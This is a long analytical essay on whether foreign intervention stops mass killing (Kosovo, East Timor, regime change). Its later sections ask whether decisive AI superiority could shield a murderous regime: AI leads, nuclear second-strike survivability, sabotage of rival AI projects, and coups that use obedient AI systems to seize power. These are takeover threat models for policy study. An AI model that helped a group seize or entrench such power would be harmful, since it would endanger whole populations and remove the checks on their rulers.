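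The Digest also seems mistaken in comparing the effect of a human rights report with that of an army. Broache and Cronin-Furman found that a single Amnesty International report raised the chance of a decline in political killing from 63 to 66.5 percent, and the Digest finds it astounding that one report could do nearly as much as an army. But the figures for reports and armies describe different kinds of killing, and a decline in political killing was already likely. They do not show that a report could replace an army against a regime intent on destroying an ethnic group.

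Using data from 1955 to 2005, Kathman and Wood found, as they had predicted, that killing rose soon after outsiders intervened, whichever side they took, and fell in the long run. The long-run fall was greatest when the interveners were impartial and stayed. Krain, by contrast, found neither an early rise nor any benefit from impartial missions. The difference may come partly from the longer period Kathman and Wood studied, which includes more missions with orders to protect civilians, and partly from timing, because a yearly total can hide a surge that lasts only weeks. The disagreement is probably not all technical, though, and both studies have too few cases to settle it.

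DeMeritt (2015), in *Delegating Death*, separates a government's decision to kill from the number of people who then die. She found that intervening against a government lowers the death toll once killing is under way. Before killing starts, supporting the government makes an order to kill less likely, while hostile intervention seems to make one more likely. This complicates the usual advice to act early, because the most effective early action in her data is to help a government that may already be brutal. Wood, Kathman and Gent (2012) found that when outside help suddenly strengthens one side in a civil war, the losing side kills more civilians, whether it is the government or the rebels.

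### What sets off mass killing

*Triggers of State-Led Mass Killing* (Chesler and Verdeja, 2025) examines when governments start killing. Conditions such as dictatorship or civil war can last for decades, so they cannot explain why a massacre begins in a particular month. Chesler and Verdeja tested seven possible triggers: government battle losses, killings of civilians by rebels, conflict spilling over a border, violent protests, non-violent protests, attempted coups and successful coups. They used event coincidence analysis, which compares how often one kind of event follows another within a set time with how often that would happen by chance. Across all countries from 1989 to 2017, battlefield losses and coups were the strongest triggers. The effects were greater in autocracies, in countries with weak rule of law, and during political instability.

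A foreign invader also inflicts battlefield losses, so the result is a reason for caution about attacking a repressive government that has not yet begun mass killing, but it is much weaker evidence about attacking one that has. Most of the losses in those years came in wars against rebels, who usually could not defeat the government quickly, whereas an army that takes the capital in two weeks gives the losing side little time to respond.

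A coup is one of the main internal checks on a murderous ruler, but it can also start a massacre, whether it succeeds or fails. In Uganda, Amin's 1971 coup led to the killing of Acholi and Langi soldiers, while the 1985 coup against Obote helped open the way for the rebels who ended the killing in the south.

The main studies ask different questions, which accounts for much of their apparent disagreement.

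| Study | Period | What it measures | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krain | 1955–1997 | Whether ongoing killing gets worse or eases | Opposing the perpetrators reduces severity |
| Kathman and Wood | 1955–2005 | Severity soon after intervention and later | Rises at first, then falls most under impartial missions |
| Broache and Cronin-Furman | 1975–2008 | Chance that killing declines | 16.5% to 22%, only where victims are an ethnic group |
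| Chesler and Verdeja | 1989–2017 | When mass killing starts | Battle losses and coups are the strongest triggers |
| Conley and Hazlett | Since 1945 | How episodes of 50,000 or more deaths end | Foreign intervention ended 4 of 43, and no neutral mission ended any |

### How neutral missions can help without ending the killing

If a peacekeeping force cut the deaths in a country from 20,000 a year to 8,000, Kathman and Wood would record a large improvement, but Conley and Hazlett would not count the atrocity as ended, because the toll would still be above their cutoff of 5,000 a year. Neutral missions can therefore save many lives without being counted as ending the worst atrocities.

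There is good evidence that UN peacekeeping missions save lives. Hultman, Kathman and Shannon (2013, reviewed in Conley-Zilkic et al.) studied missions from 1991 to 2008 and found that larger deployments with more police reduced violence against civilians. But these missions mostly depend on the consent of the warring sides. A government that intends to destroy a group can refuse consent, or give it and then ignore the peacekeepers.

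The UN's six "safe areas" in Bosnia all came under repeated attack, and four survived. Srebrenica fell in July 1995, and Bosnian Serb forces murdered about 8,000 men and boys. A safe haven in northern Iraq worked better in 1991, when American and allied forces protected Kurds who had fled Saddam Hussein's army. But that protection depended on the army's recent defeat in the Gulf War, which had badly damaged it. It also helped that the people in danger were concentrated in one area.

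### Kosovo in 1999

Most people in Kosovo, a province of Serbia in what was then Yugoslavia, were ethnic Albanians. From early 1998, Yugoslav and Serbian forces fought the Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA), an Albanian guerrilla group, and burned villages they suspected of supporting it. About 2,000 people had died by March 1999. After peace talks failed, NATO began bombing Yugoslavia on 24 March and continued for eleven weeks.

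Killings and expulsions surged during NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia. Yugoslav soldiers, police and paramilitaries drove roughly 850,000 Albanians out of Kosovo. A team led by the statistician Patrick Ball estimated that 10,356 Albanians were killed between 20 March and 12 June, with a likely range of about 9,000 to 12,100. Deaths rose from an average of about five a day over the previous year to more than 120 a day.

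The bombing probably caused only part of the surge. If it had caused all of it, it would be hard to defend as a way of saving lives. Yugoslavia had moved extra forces into and around Kosovo before March, and its offensive began around 20 March, when international monitors left. Ball's team compared the timing of deaths and refugee movements with records of NATO air strikes and KLA attacks, and found that neither the strikes nor the attacks explained the pattern. In 2009 a UN tribunal convicted five senior Yugoslav and Serbian officials over the expulsions. Its judges concluded that the leadership had treated the bombing as an opportunity it had prepared for.

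That conclusion still leaves NATO with some responsibility. The bombing gave Yugoslav leaders cover and removed their remaining reason for restraint. NATO governments had expected Yugoslavia to give in within days, and they had no ground force ready to stop small units from going house to house. They had threatened the killers without taking away their means to kill, which Kathman and Wood's theory suggests is the most dangerous combination.

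Yugoslavia yielded in June, NATO-led troops entered Kosovo, and most of the refugees returned within weeks. Some Albanians then killed hundreds of Serbs and Roma, and well over 100,000 more fled. As in Uganda twenty years earlier, the end of one side's violence allowed its victims to take revenge. Slobodan Milošević, the Yugoslav president, stayed in office until Serbians forced him out in October 2000, after he refused to accept losing an election.

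Kuperman argues in *The Moral Hazard of Humanitarian Intervention* that the hope of intervention helped to bring about the violence. He compares intervention to insurance. People with insured cars may take less care to prevent theft, and a weak group that expects rescue may start a rebellion it can't win. Some rebels may even provoke massacres of their own people to bring in outsiders. Blattman says in his university lectures, *Order & Violence*, that leaders of the Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA) openly acknowledged such a strategy.

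Kuperman cites a study by Harff and Gurr, who found that the victim group had challenged the state's authority in at least 30 of 44 episodes. He also cites a finding that states became 18 times more likely to commit mass killing when both the guerrilla threat and civilian support for the guerrillas rose from moderate to high. He concedes that this doesn't prove causation, since atrocities also drive people to support guerrillas.

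His argument explains a good deal about the KLA, but it is much weaker as a general case against intervention. Very few persecuted groups rebel. By one count he quotes, only 22 of 268 disadvantaged groups were in serious armed revolt in 1995. A credible threat to intervene may also deter governments. *The Road to Hell?*, a paper in the *American Journal of Political Science*, uses a formal model to weigh this effect against the encouragement the threat gives rebels. The argument also does not apply to Europe's Jews or Cambodia's Cham, who had not risked rebellion in the hope that a foreign army would intervene.

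### East Timor in 1999

Indonesia invaded East Timor in 1975. Its occupation caused at least 100,000 deaths, and no foreign state went to war to end it. On 30 August 1999, nearly four in five voters chose independence in a UN-run referendum. Militias backed by the Indonesian army responded by burning towns and driving about 250,000 people across the border into Indonesian West Timor. They killed more than a thousand people that year, most of them after the vote. President B. J. Habibie agreed on 12 September to admit an international force, and Australian-led troops landed on 20 September.

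The 1999 intervention in East Timor is often described as a successful military rescue, and Butcher and colleagues list it among the cases where outsiders may have cut atrocities short. Smith and Jarvis (2018), in *Ending Mass Atrocities*, disagree. Combining existing data on the violence with eyewitness accounts and new interviews, they found that the September violence had ended before the foreign troops arrived. Indonesia's leaders were divided over the violence, and politics in Jakarta and East Timor, together with diplomatic pressure, led them to bring the militias under control.

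Indonesia was under considerable pressure. It was still recovering from a financial crisis and needed loans from the International Monetary Fund, which put its lending in doubt. The United States also suspended military cooperation. Similarly, in El Salvador in the 1980s, the government reduced its violence against civilians after the US Congress threatened to cut aid. Yugoslavia, already under sanctions in 1999, had much less to lose by defying Western governments.

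Smith and Jarvis's dates show that foreign soldiers did not physically stop the September killing, but they do not show that the soldiers were irrelevant. Habibie agreed to admit the force eight days before it landed, and after that the Indonesian army knew that foreigners would soon be in the towns where the militias were operating. The troops also made it harder for the militias to return. The World Peace Foundation, which funded the research, has long been sceptical of rescue stories, but that is a weak reason to doubt a finding about dates. Outside pressure seems to have worked on a government that was willing to give up the territory, but it might have achieved nothing against leaders who saw the killing as essential.

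### When outsiders replace the government

Removing a regime creates risks that bombing or peacekeeping may not. In *Catastrophic Success* (2021), the political scientist Alexander Downes studied two centuries of foreign-imposed regime change and found that it tends to make civil war more likely in the following decade. He gives two main reasons. An invasion can scatter the defeated army, leaving thousands of armed men with no income and no place in the new order. The new ruler must also satisfy both the foreign power that installed him and his own people, and the two often want opposite things.

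Defeated forces remained a threat after the wars in both Uganda and Cambodia. Amin's soldiers fled across the Ugandan border with their weapons and raided West Nile, and the Khmer Rouge rebuilt their forces on the Thai border. The risk of civil war varies with the kind of regime change. Downes found it greatest when outsiders only install a new leader, while restoring a recently deposed ruler did not carry the same risk. Goran Peic and Dan Reiter, who studied the years 1920 to 2004, put more weight on the damage war does to the state and on attempts to replace its institutions. Germany after 1945 had both and avoided civil war, but the Allies occupied the whole country with very large armies.

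These studies should make anyone cautious about invading, but whether civil war follows is the wrong measure of overthrowing a genocidal regime. Cambodia's civil war lasted for years after 1979, so the invasion would count as a failure by that standard, even though far fewer people died than under the Khmer Rouge. Uganda is more worrying because the later war there probably killed civilians as fast as the old regime had.

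### Interveners choose their cases

In all of these comparisons, the places where outsiders intervened differ from the places where they did not, partly because governments tend to fight regimes they can beat. If weak regimes would also have stopped killing sooner without intervention, the studies overstate its effect. Killing also sometimes slows because few victims remain within reach, as in occupied Poland after the autumn of 1942, so an army that arrives late may get credit for a decline it did not cause.

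The bias can also make intervention look less effective than it is. Blattman, drawing on research by the political scientist Virginia Page Fortna, notes that peacekeepers seem to go to the harder conflicts, especially where the two sides can't agree on a solution. Simply comparing conflicts with and without peacekeepers would then understate what they achieve. If outsiders step in when a massacre is about to get worse, the early rise in killing that Kathman and Wood found could be partly the reason for the intervention instead of its result.

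Researchers can adjust for differences they can measure, such as the size of an army or the length of a war, but have much more trouble adjusting for a leader's private plans, which may matter most. Bernd Beber found a way around this problem in studying peace talks. Mediation was more likely in the summer, for reasons that had little to do with the wars themselves, so he used the season to separate the effect of mediators from the kinds of conflict they choose. He found that mediators made a settlement more likely, although a simple comparison of conflicts with and without mediation showed almost no difference.

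Researchers can't use the time of year to isolate the effect of invasion on killing, because countries don't invade for that reason alone and there have been too few invasions of genocidal regimes. This leaves room for disagreement about cases such as Darfur. Krain's simulation suggested that challenging Sudan's government and its militias in the first year would probably have reduced the killing in the next. In 2007 Mahmood Mamdani asked why an intervention there would not escalate the violence, as the invasion of Iraq had done.

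## Whether AI superiority could put a regime beyond outside attack

The studies of intervention deal with regimes that outsiders were able to attack. A regime with decisive AI superiority would by definition be safe from outside attack. An invasion of a nuclear-armed regime is already very unlikely, but other nuclear powers can still threaten it in return. A large enough lead in AI might protect a regime and also let it disarm its rivals.

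In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman ask whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it possible to build lasting institutions. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They list foreign intervention first among the reasons past states fell, and their examples include Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", which lasted 12 years, and the Aztec empire. Outsiders can also weaken a regime without invading. They cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people elsewhere were obviously richer and happier.

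A regime that ruled a unified world could not be defeated from outside, because there would be no outsiders. Finnveden and colleagues think an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance could also keep that dominance. It could make enough loyal AI systems to watch everyone else, and stop anyone from building weapons of mass destruction or becoming a rival power.

They claim only that this is feasible, and they assume that one institution already dominates. Stephen Clare says more about how such dominance could arise in an essay for 80,000 Hours. He thinks AI could speed up research on weapons, surveillance and cyberattack, and he points to the Gulf War of 1991, when American precision weapons and computing overwhelmed Iraq. With a large enough advantage, a state might be able to make its rivals hand over control of critical systems just by threatening them. The Gulf War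 is a mixed example, though, because Saddam Hussein was still in power when it ended.

The argument has four links, and each depends on the one before.

| Link | What it needs | Where it may break |
|---|---|---|
| A lead in AI | The leader stays well ahead of everyone else | Rivals copy, steal or catch up |
| Faster research and production | AI does most of the engineering, and factories keep pace | Materials, testing, foreign suppliers |
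| A military, cyber and intelligence edge | New weapons work first time and in large numbers | Cheap countermeasures, slow armies |
| Rivals unable to attack | Rivals cannot invade, retaliate or sabotage | Surviving nuclear weapons, early sabotage |

### How long a lead could last

A lead in AI is worth little if rivals can copy it within months. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the best closed ones. Companies hold back some of their best systems, so a government with access to those could be further ahead than that. But Chinese companies make many of the strongest open models, so it is hard to believe that the United States now has a decisive lead.

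Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), expects technology to keep spreading by default. Forethought is a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Davidson cites OpenAI's 2024 announcement of its o1 model, which included a graph of performance against computing power and was enough by itself to make similar systems much easier to reproduce. Rivals can also train their own models on the output of any AI that a company sells access to, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart to learn how it works.

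He adds an economic reason. AI that does mental work is worth most when combined with factories, workers and raw materials, and most of those are outside the leading country. Workers in Germany might use American AI to learn how to build better robots with their existing machines, and the robots would be in Germany. The US government could ban sales of AI abroad, but American companies would lose a lot of revenue and might lose customers to Chinese competitors.

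A commenter on the forum LessWrong, replying to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, argues that spying, leaking and copying happen at human speed. If one country's research ran at 100 times the normal pace, its secrets would not leak 100 times faster, and a rival four months behind would lack more than thirty years of ordinary progress.

The reply is right that a lead of months can mean very different things. But the hundredfold speed-up is only an illustration. Nobody has shown that research as a whole could run that fast, and experiments and construction take time however quickly researchers think. Rivals would also have AI, and could use it to copy and spy faster.

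A country can also match the best AI models and still fall behind. A 2026 report from RAND, an American research organisation, examines when an early lead in AGI becomes lasting dominance. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, by the same author, explains that the report models a leader and a follower competing in AI capabilities, in the use of AI across the economy and in computing infrastructure. In this model, the leader pulls away without limit if better AI speeds up AI research, but it can also gain a decisive advantage in other ways. A follower that builds an equally good AI model may still lack the data centres to run it widely. Epoch's four-month figure therefore probably understates how far behind a country can be.

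### Outgrowing everyone else

Davidson asks whether the leading country could win without a fight, by growing until the rest of the world no longer mattered economically. When economies all grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes stay the same. If AI could do both mental and physical work, a country could spend its output on more AI and robots, which would produce more output, and growth would speed up as the economy grew. He illustrates this with a hyperbolic equation:

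Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. An economy with output Y grows at the rate kY, so one that is 50 percent larger grows 50 percent faster. Suppose a country starts with 60 percent of world output and does not trade with other countries, which trade among themselves. It has about 86 percent of world output by the time its economy has grown tenfold, and 98 percent by the time it has grown a hundredfold.

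Under the same equation, a country with less than half of world output is at a disadvantage, because the others can form a trading bloc and outgrow it. The United States produces about a quarter. Davidson thinks its share could reach about 70 percent if it gained as much from AI as Britain did from the industrial revolution, when Britain's share rose eightfold. A share of a quarter cannot rise eightfold, so the calculation makes sense only if the ratio of American to foreign output does, from 1:3 to 8:3, which gives 73 percent. Britain's rise took generations, which gave its rivals time to respond.

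No country makes everything it needs, and advanced chips depend on suppliers in many countries, so cutting off trade would hurt the leader too. Davidson notes that if output everywhere fell to a third, a country with more than half of the world economy would still have more than half. He tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only if it made a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology spreading. He acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much, and he does not consider whether other countries would use force to stop the leader.

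A large economy does not protect a regime until it produces weapons. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) forecasts that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture, even without better robots. The forecast is based partly on the financial accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes up 28 to 48 percent of their spending, overheads such as legal and finance staff 21 to 22 percent, and making and launching their products 31 to 51 percent.

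AI might do most of the research and office work, but even if it did all of it for nothing, total costs would fall by only a half to two-thirds. For total costs to fall to a tenth, production costs, which include welders, materials and parts, would also have to fall by between two-thirds and four-fifths. Pimpale replies that many parts are expensive because of the design and testing behind them. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its components may cost a few thousand. This is a fair point about satellites, which companies make in small numbers, but a tenfold saving across military hardware still seems optimistic.

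### Whether nuclear retaliation would survive

A regime can't dominate rivals who can still destroy its cities. In 80,000 Hours' interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* (2026), the guests argue that rivals would keep this ability. Both work with the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Lalwani is a former White House technology official. They explain that, to escape retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy nearly all of the other side's weapons at once, cut its leaders off from them, or shoot down whatever the other side launched in reply.

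Submarines are the hardest targets. Radar does not work through seawater, the oceans are noisy, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could combine data from thousands of sensors to find faint traces of them, but a defender could respond by playing recorded submarine noise underwater. Missile launchers on trucks are easier to find, and AI is good at picking out vehicles in satellite images. But crews can hide the launchers under netting or in tunnels, move them at night and surround them with decoys. Many of these countermeasures are cheap and need no advanced technology.

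Winter-Levy and Lalwani think the most plausible weak point is the vulnerability of command networks to cyberattack. Even an attack that only delayed retaliation could give the attacker time to destroy the remaining launchers. But the attacker could not rehearse the attack against the real network without risking a nuclear war. Some states have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. The Soviet Union built a semi-automatic retaliation system called Dead Hand, and British submarines carry a letter of instructions from the prime minister.

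Pimpale thinks these defences have held mainly because defeating them was too expensive. A large fleet of radar satellites could spot the wakes of moving submarines, and satellites with lasers could detect submarines down to about 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones could then follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit could shoot down any missiles that survived a first strike. More accurate missiles could also carry smaller warheads, cutting the deaths from a first strike to tens of thousands, which he thinks would make leaders more willing to consider one.

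Pimpale imagines a missile that costs $1 million and an interceptor that costs $10 million, so each extra missile forces the defender to spend ten times as much as the attacker. He forecasts that AI will bring a tenfold saving, which would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile. Defence would be cheaper than attack if AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, but that would be a hundredfold saving.

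The ratio is worse for interceptors in orbit, because most of them are over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on LessWrong, estimates that reliably destroying a single North Korean Hwasong-18 missile would take more than 1,600 interceptors. At $100,000 each, they would cost at least $160 million. Even 50,000 interceptors could stop only about 30 such missiles launched together from the same area.

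Missile defence does not have to work alone, however. Suppose a first strike destroys each warhead with probability s, and the defences stop each survivor with probability d. If the chances are independent, the probability that none of n warheads gets through is:

(1 − (1 − s)(1 − d))ⁿ

The LessWrong essay puts China's arsenal at about 600 warheads. If a first strike destroyed 95 percent of them and defences stopped 90 percent of the rest, about three would get through on average, and the chance that none did would be 5 percent. If both figures were 99 percent, that chance would be 94 percent. But failures would come in clusters, because an attacker who misses a submarine misses all its missiles. For the same averages, clustering makes it more likely that no warheads get through, but makes any failure much worse.

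A small improvement in both layers therefore changes the result greatly. This supports Pimpale's worry, but it also supports his opponents, because the attacker could not test either layer against the real target. A leader would have to risk whole cities on the difference between 95 and 99 percent while the other side worked to change the number. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States, China and Russia are all seeking to modernise their arsenals, including by deploying more strategic weapons.

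The LessWrong essay argues that China would probably keep its deterrent, because it has its own AI industry and could use it to build new defences. Russia has many more warheads but almost no ability to compete in AI, so its economy and forces might slowly become obsolete. Smaller nuclear states would be the easiest to disarm. On this view, nuclear weapons give a country time, but a country without advanced AI has no good way to use it.

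Building a shield also takes time. The Trump administration estimated three years for Golden Dome, its planned missile defence system, which the LessWrong author considers generous. A rival could use those years to add warheads or find ways around the shield, such as nuclear torpedoes against coastal cities. Winter-Levy says the outcome depends on whether AI creates new military advantages faster than threatened states can adapt. If progress were very fast, a rival could be vulnerable for a few months or years before it caught up. But the attacker's armed forces would also have to adapt, by testing unfamiliar weapons, training with them and persuading a leader to rely on them. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, is also sceptical of miracle weapons. It argues that in a land war, even an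 attacker whose AGI found the least costly way through prepared defences would still suffer substantial losses.

The case that a country could still retaliate against an attacker with superior AI is stronger for China, and for Russia in the near term, because the attacker would need to be nearly certain of destroying their arsenals. It is weaker for a state with a few dozen warheads, so AI superiority could also endanger murderous regimes that rely on small arsenals. If the United States held the lead, North Korea's nuclear deterrent might become less reliable.

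Winter-Levy and Lalwani add that leaders may not use such an advantage. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for several years after 1945 and did not use them to conquer the world, partly for moral and political reasons. This precedent offers little reassurance if the regime with the advantage is genocidal. In the discussion under the LessWrong essay, its author argues that an authoritarian government would have fewer qualms about accepting losses, so it might strike with a smaller lead than a democracy would need. Automation could make this worse, because a regime whose machines did the work would have less practical need to protect its own civilians.

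### Being too costly to attack

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. A regime that only wants to be unbeatable at home needs much less. It has to make an invasion more damaging to its rivals than they are willing to accept.

The nuclear objection therefore does not show that outsiders could defeat the regime. If Chinese or American nuclear missiles survived an AI-enabled attack, the threat of retaliation would keep the regime from ruling China or the United States, but it would not make either country any better able to invade the regime and free its prisoners.

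Winter-Levy and Lalwani also point out that the United States lost to the Vietnamese communists and the Taliban despite its overwhelming technological lead. Those defeats are good evidence that such a lead does not let a state govern a hostile population abroad, but not that anyone could have overthrown the American government.

North Korea shows that a state with few resources can deter much richer opponents. The combined economies of the United States and South Korea are about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, according to Winter-Levy and Lalwani, yet it resists pressure from both because a war would do them too much harm.

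In a simple model, a potential attacker goes to war if pB > C, where p is its chance of winning, B is the value it places on victory and C is the losses it expects from the war. Suppose a neighbour values victory at 10 and has a 90 percent chance of winning, with expected losses of 4. It attacks, because 9 is more than 4. If AI-controlled defences cut its chance of winning to 45 percent and raised its expected losses to 8, it would not attack, because 4.5 is less than 8, even though it would still win nearly half the time. The regime would then have deterred the attack without decisive AI superiority, and its victims would be no more likely to be rescued by a foreign army than if it had such superiority.

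AI could also remove a weakness that helped bring down the Khmer Rouge and Amin, whose purged armies had little will to fight for them. Autonomous weapons would not desert, and a leader who controlled them directly would not need the loyalty of many officers.

In *The Front-Running Catastrophe*, Edson Reistad, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that mass surveillance, autonomous weapons and AI for internal security need weaker AI than the kind that could escape human control and wipe out humanity, and that they may not even need AGI. If he is right, dangerous regimes could entrench themselves well before anyone builds the most powerful systems. But his argument is mostly about control at home, and a regime's lead over its own population does not help it hold off foreign armies that also have AI.

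The amount of AI a regime would need to deter an invasion is therefore uncertain and depends on its neighbours. Vietnam and Tanzania had lost territory or civilians to the regimes they invaded, so they would have accepted heavier losses than a state that had not been attacked. A regime that did not attack its neighbours might need very little extra protection. It might not need its own AI industry either, because an ally could supply the systems, as China supplied arms to the Khmer Rouge.

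### Sabotage before the lead becomes decisive

Rivals who expect to lose the ability to attack later have a reason to act early. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, bases a proposal on this incentive. The paper is about superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost every mental task. It argues that no great power would stand by while another turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance. Rivals would threaten to sabotage the project, and this threat could keep everyone from racing ahead. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

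Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that states would probably threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects anyway, and that the right stabilising measures could turn these threats into a system of deterrence. Sabotage could start with secretly degrading a rival's training runs. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists cyberattacks on data centres and physical strikes on the computing and energy infrastructure behind them. Governments do sometimes bomb projects they fear, as the United States and Israel did to Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, whereas an attack on American or Chinese data centres would risk nuclear war.

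The threat works only if rivals can detect the danger in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than the proposal suggests. Satellites can find a large data centre but can't show what is running inside it. A government might then bomb a harmless project or miss a dangerous one, especially if the breakthrough came from a better method rather than a larger data centre.

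Critics also dispute whether the arrangement would be stable. *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, another LessWrong essay, argues that it never settles into a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which neither side gains by changing course alone, and that the uncertainty makes miscalculation more likely. The game in RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* does have an equilibrium, but in its simplest version the United States and China sabotage each other. This version is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each country does better by sabotaging whatever the other does, although both would grow faster if neither did.

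These results are closer than they look, because sabotage happens in RAND's equilibrium, whereas deterrence succeeds when nobody has to carry out the threat. The one-shot game leaves out the fear of future punishment that makes nuclear deterrence work, though later versions in the same paper add repeated play, "wonder weapons" and pre-emptive strikes. A simple model can't predict how real governments would behave, but this one gives a reason to doubt that sabotage would remain only a threat. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026) adds that great powers that feared subjugation have sometimes started preventive wars.

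Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, sets out the premise behind MAIM, that the first country to build superintelligence could use it to build still better AI, strengthen its cyber forces and dominate the world. A government that doubted this would have little reason to risk war over a data centre. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, would rather make a country's AI industry resilient, so that a rival's early lead is less frightening. This conflicts with MAIM to some extent, since nobody can threaten data centres that can survive sabotage.

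Sabotage would also have to come early to stop a murderous regime. Pimpale notes that once a country's lead is large enough, it has already trained the AI it needs. Early on, nobody may know that the government will commit mass murder. Rivals would be acting out of fear for their own security, as the states that overthrew murderous regimes mostly did, and they might not sabotage a country they trusted.

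### Any state could hold the lead

Only a few countries could plausibly get far ahead in AI, and Davidson names the United States and China. A dictatorship without a large AI industry is therefore unlikely to gain decisive superiority by itself. A would-be dictator might find it easier to take over a country that already had the lead.

Davidson uses the United States as his example. He thinks it would normally struggle to keep its technology to itself, because companies compete to sell abroad and many Americans would object to impoverishing other democracies. A small group that seized power in a coup could ignore those objections. If obedient AI systems ran much of the government and the economy, the group could also block the exports that help other countries catch up. The spread of technology, the safeguard Davidson relies on most, is therefore weakest when the government is most dangerous.

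A democracy's allies might also have helped it build its lead. Davidson thinks the most likely way to outgrow authoritarian countries is for the United States and its allies, which together already produce more than half of world output, to extend their controls on AI chip exports. Some members could later outgrow the others in the same way, but he thinks a shared ideology such as democracy could well hold the bloc together. A coup in one member would break that bond. The others would then face a dictatorship whose advantage they had helped create, and they might depend on its AI for their own defence.

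The same danger applies to international bodies. A world authority strong enough to stop dangerous AI projects could prevent any one state from gaining decisive superiority, but 80,000 Hours warns that a totalitarian group might capture it without force, as such groups have captured democracies. The economist Caplan worries that fear of catastrophes such as pandemics or uncontrolled AI could lead governments to accept surveillance that would make such a takeover easier. Clare is unsure how to weigh the two risks.

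## How long and how deadly a regime could be without an outside check

If a regime with decisive AI superiority began killing people on a vast scale, no foreign army could stop it as Vietnam stopped the Khmer Rouge. It is doubtful that any state could get so far ahead, and one that did would still share the world with other countries and have to control its own officials, soldiers and subjects.

### What other countries could do without an army

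Other countries can weaken a totalitarian regime simply by being better places to live. *The totalitarian threat* (Caplan 2008), which Bryan Caplan had summarised on Econlib (2005), argues that they weakened the Soviet Union this way. A regime needs successors who still believe in it, and isolating them from more successful countries would protect their belief. But isolation would also leave the regime dangerously far behind those countries, so the regime has to expose its future leaders to the influences most likely to change their minds.

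Decisive AI superiority would largely remove this dilemma. A government whose AI systems did its research would not need to learn from foreigners, so it could keep its future leaders at home. Its country might also be the richest in the world, in which case officials who travelled abroad would come back more convinced of the regime's merits.

Even when a better example abroad undermines a regime, it does so slowly. Stalin had done most of his killing by 1953, but the Communist Party kept power until 1991. North Korea has had a much richer South Korea next door for decades but still has its prison camps.

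Refuge can save people long before a regime is defeated. More than half of Germany's Jews had emigrated by September 1939, though many had only reached countries that Germany later conquered. The regime banned Jewish emigration in October 1941, as it turned to mass murder.

Emigration can also weaken a government. Roughly three million people left East Germany before it built the Berlin Wall in 1961. When Hungary opened its border with Austria in 1989, tens of thousands more East Germans left through it, and their government collapsed within months. But by then the Soviet Union was no longer willing to send troops to save that government. A regime with autonomous patrols and AI surveillance could close its borders more tightly than East Germany did. Those who escaped could publish what they had seen, but they could not return with a foreign army as the Ugandan exiles did.

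Threats of punishment seem weaker still. The Allies promised in December 1942 to punish the murderers of Europe's Jews, but the murders continued. In 2009 the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Omar al-Bashir, Sudan's president, over the killings in Darfur. He governed for another ten years, until his own army removed him, and Sudan did not hand him over. A threat of trial matters mainly to people who expect to lose power. The leaders of a regime that no foreign power could defeat would have little to fear, though junior officials might be more careful if they thought it could fall from within.

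### A model of how long the regime would last

Hazard rates give a rough idea of what losing the outside check would do. Suppose that endings arrive at a constant rate of h a year. The expected duration is then 1/h, so a regime with a 10 percent hazard rate lasts ten years on average. If a share p of endings come from foreign armies, the hazard from everything else is (1 − p)h. Without the foreign endings, the expected duration becomes:

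1 / ((1 − p)h)

Without an outside check, a regime would last 1/(1 − p) times as long. If p is 4/43, the share of mass killings since 1945 that foreign intervention ended, the multiplier is 1.10. A regime that would have lasted ten years would last eleven, so on these figures losing the outside check makes little difference to how long it lasts.

Losing the outside check matters much more if AI also protects the regime from its own people. Suppose AI multiplies every other hazard by r. The expected duration, as a multiple of the original, is then 1/(p + r(1 − p)) with the outside check and 1/(r(1 − p)) without it. If r is a tenth, these multiples are 5.4 and 11.0, so losing the check about doubles the duration. Without AI's protection, losing it adds only about a tenth.

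| Other hazards | Expected duration with the outside check | Expected duration without it | Effect of losing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 10 years | 11 years | × 1.1 |
| Cut to a half | 18 years | 22 years | × 1.2 |
| Cut to a tenth | 54 years | 110 years | × 2.0 |
| Cut to a hundredth | 98 years | 1,103 years | × 11.3 |

The risk of foreign defeat also limits how long a regime lasts on average. Even if AI removed every other hazard, the average would be about 108 years, because 1/p is 10.75 decades. Without the risk of foreign defeat, the average would have no upper limit.

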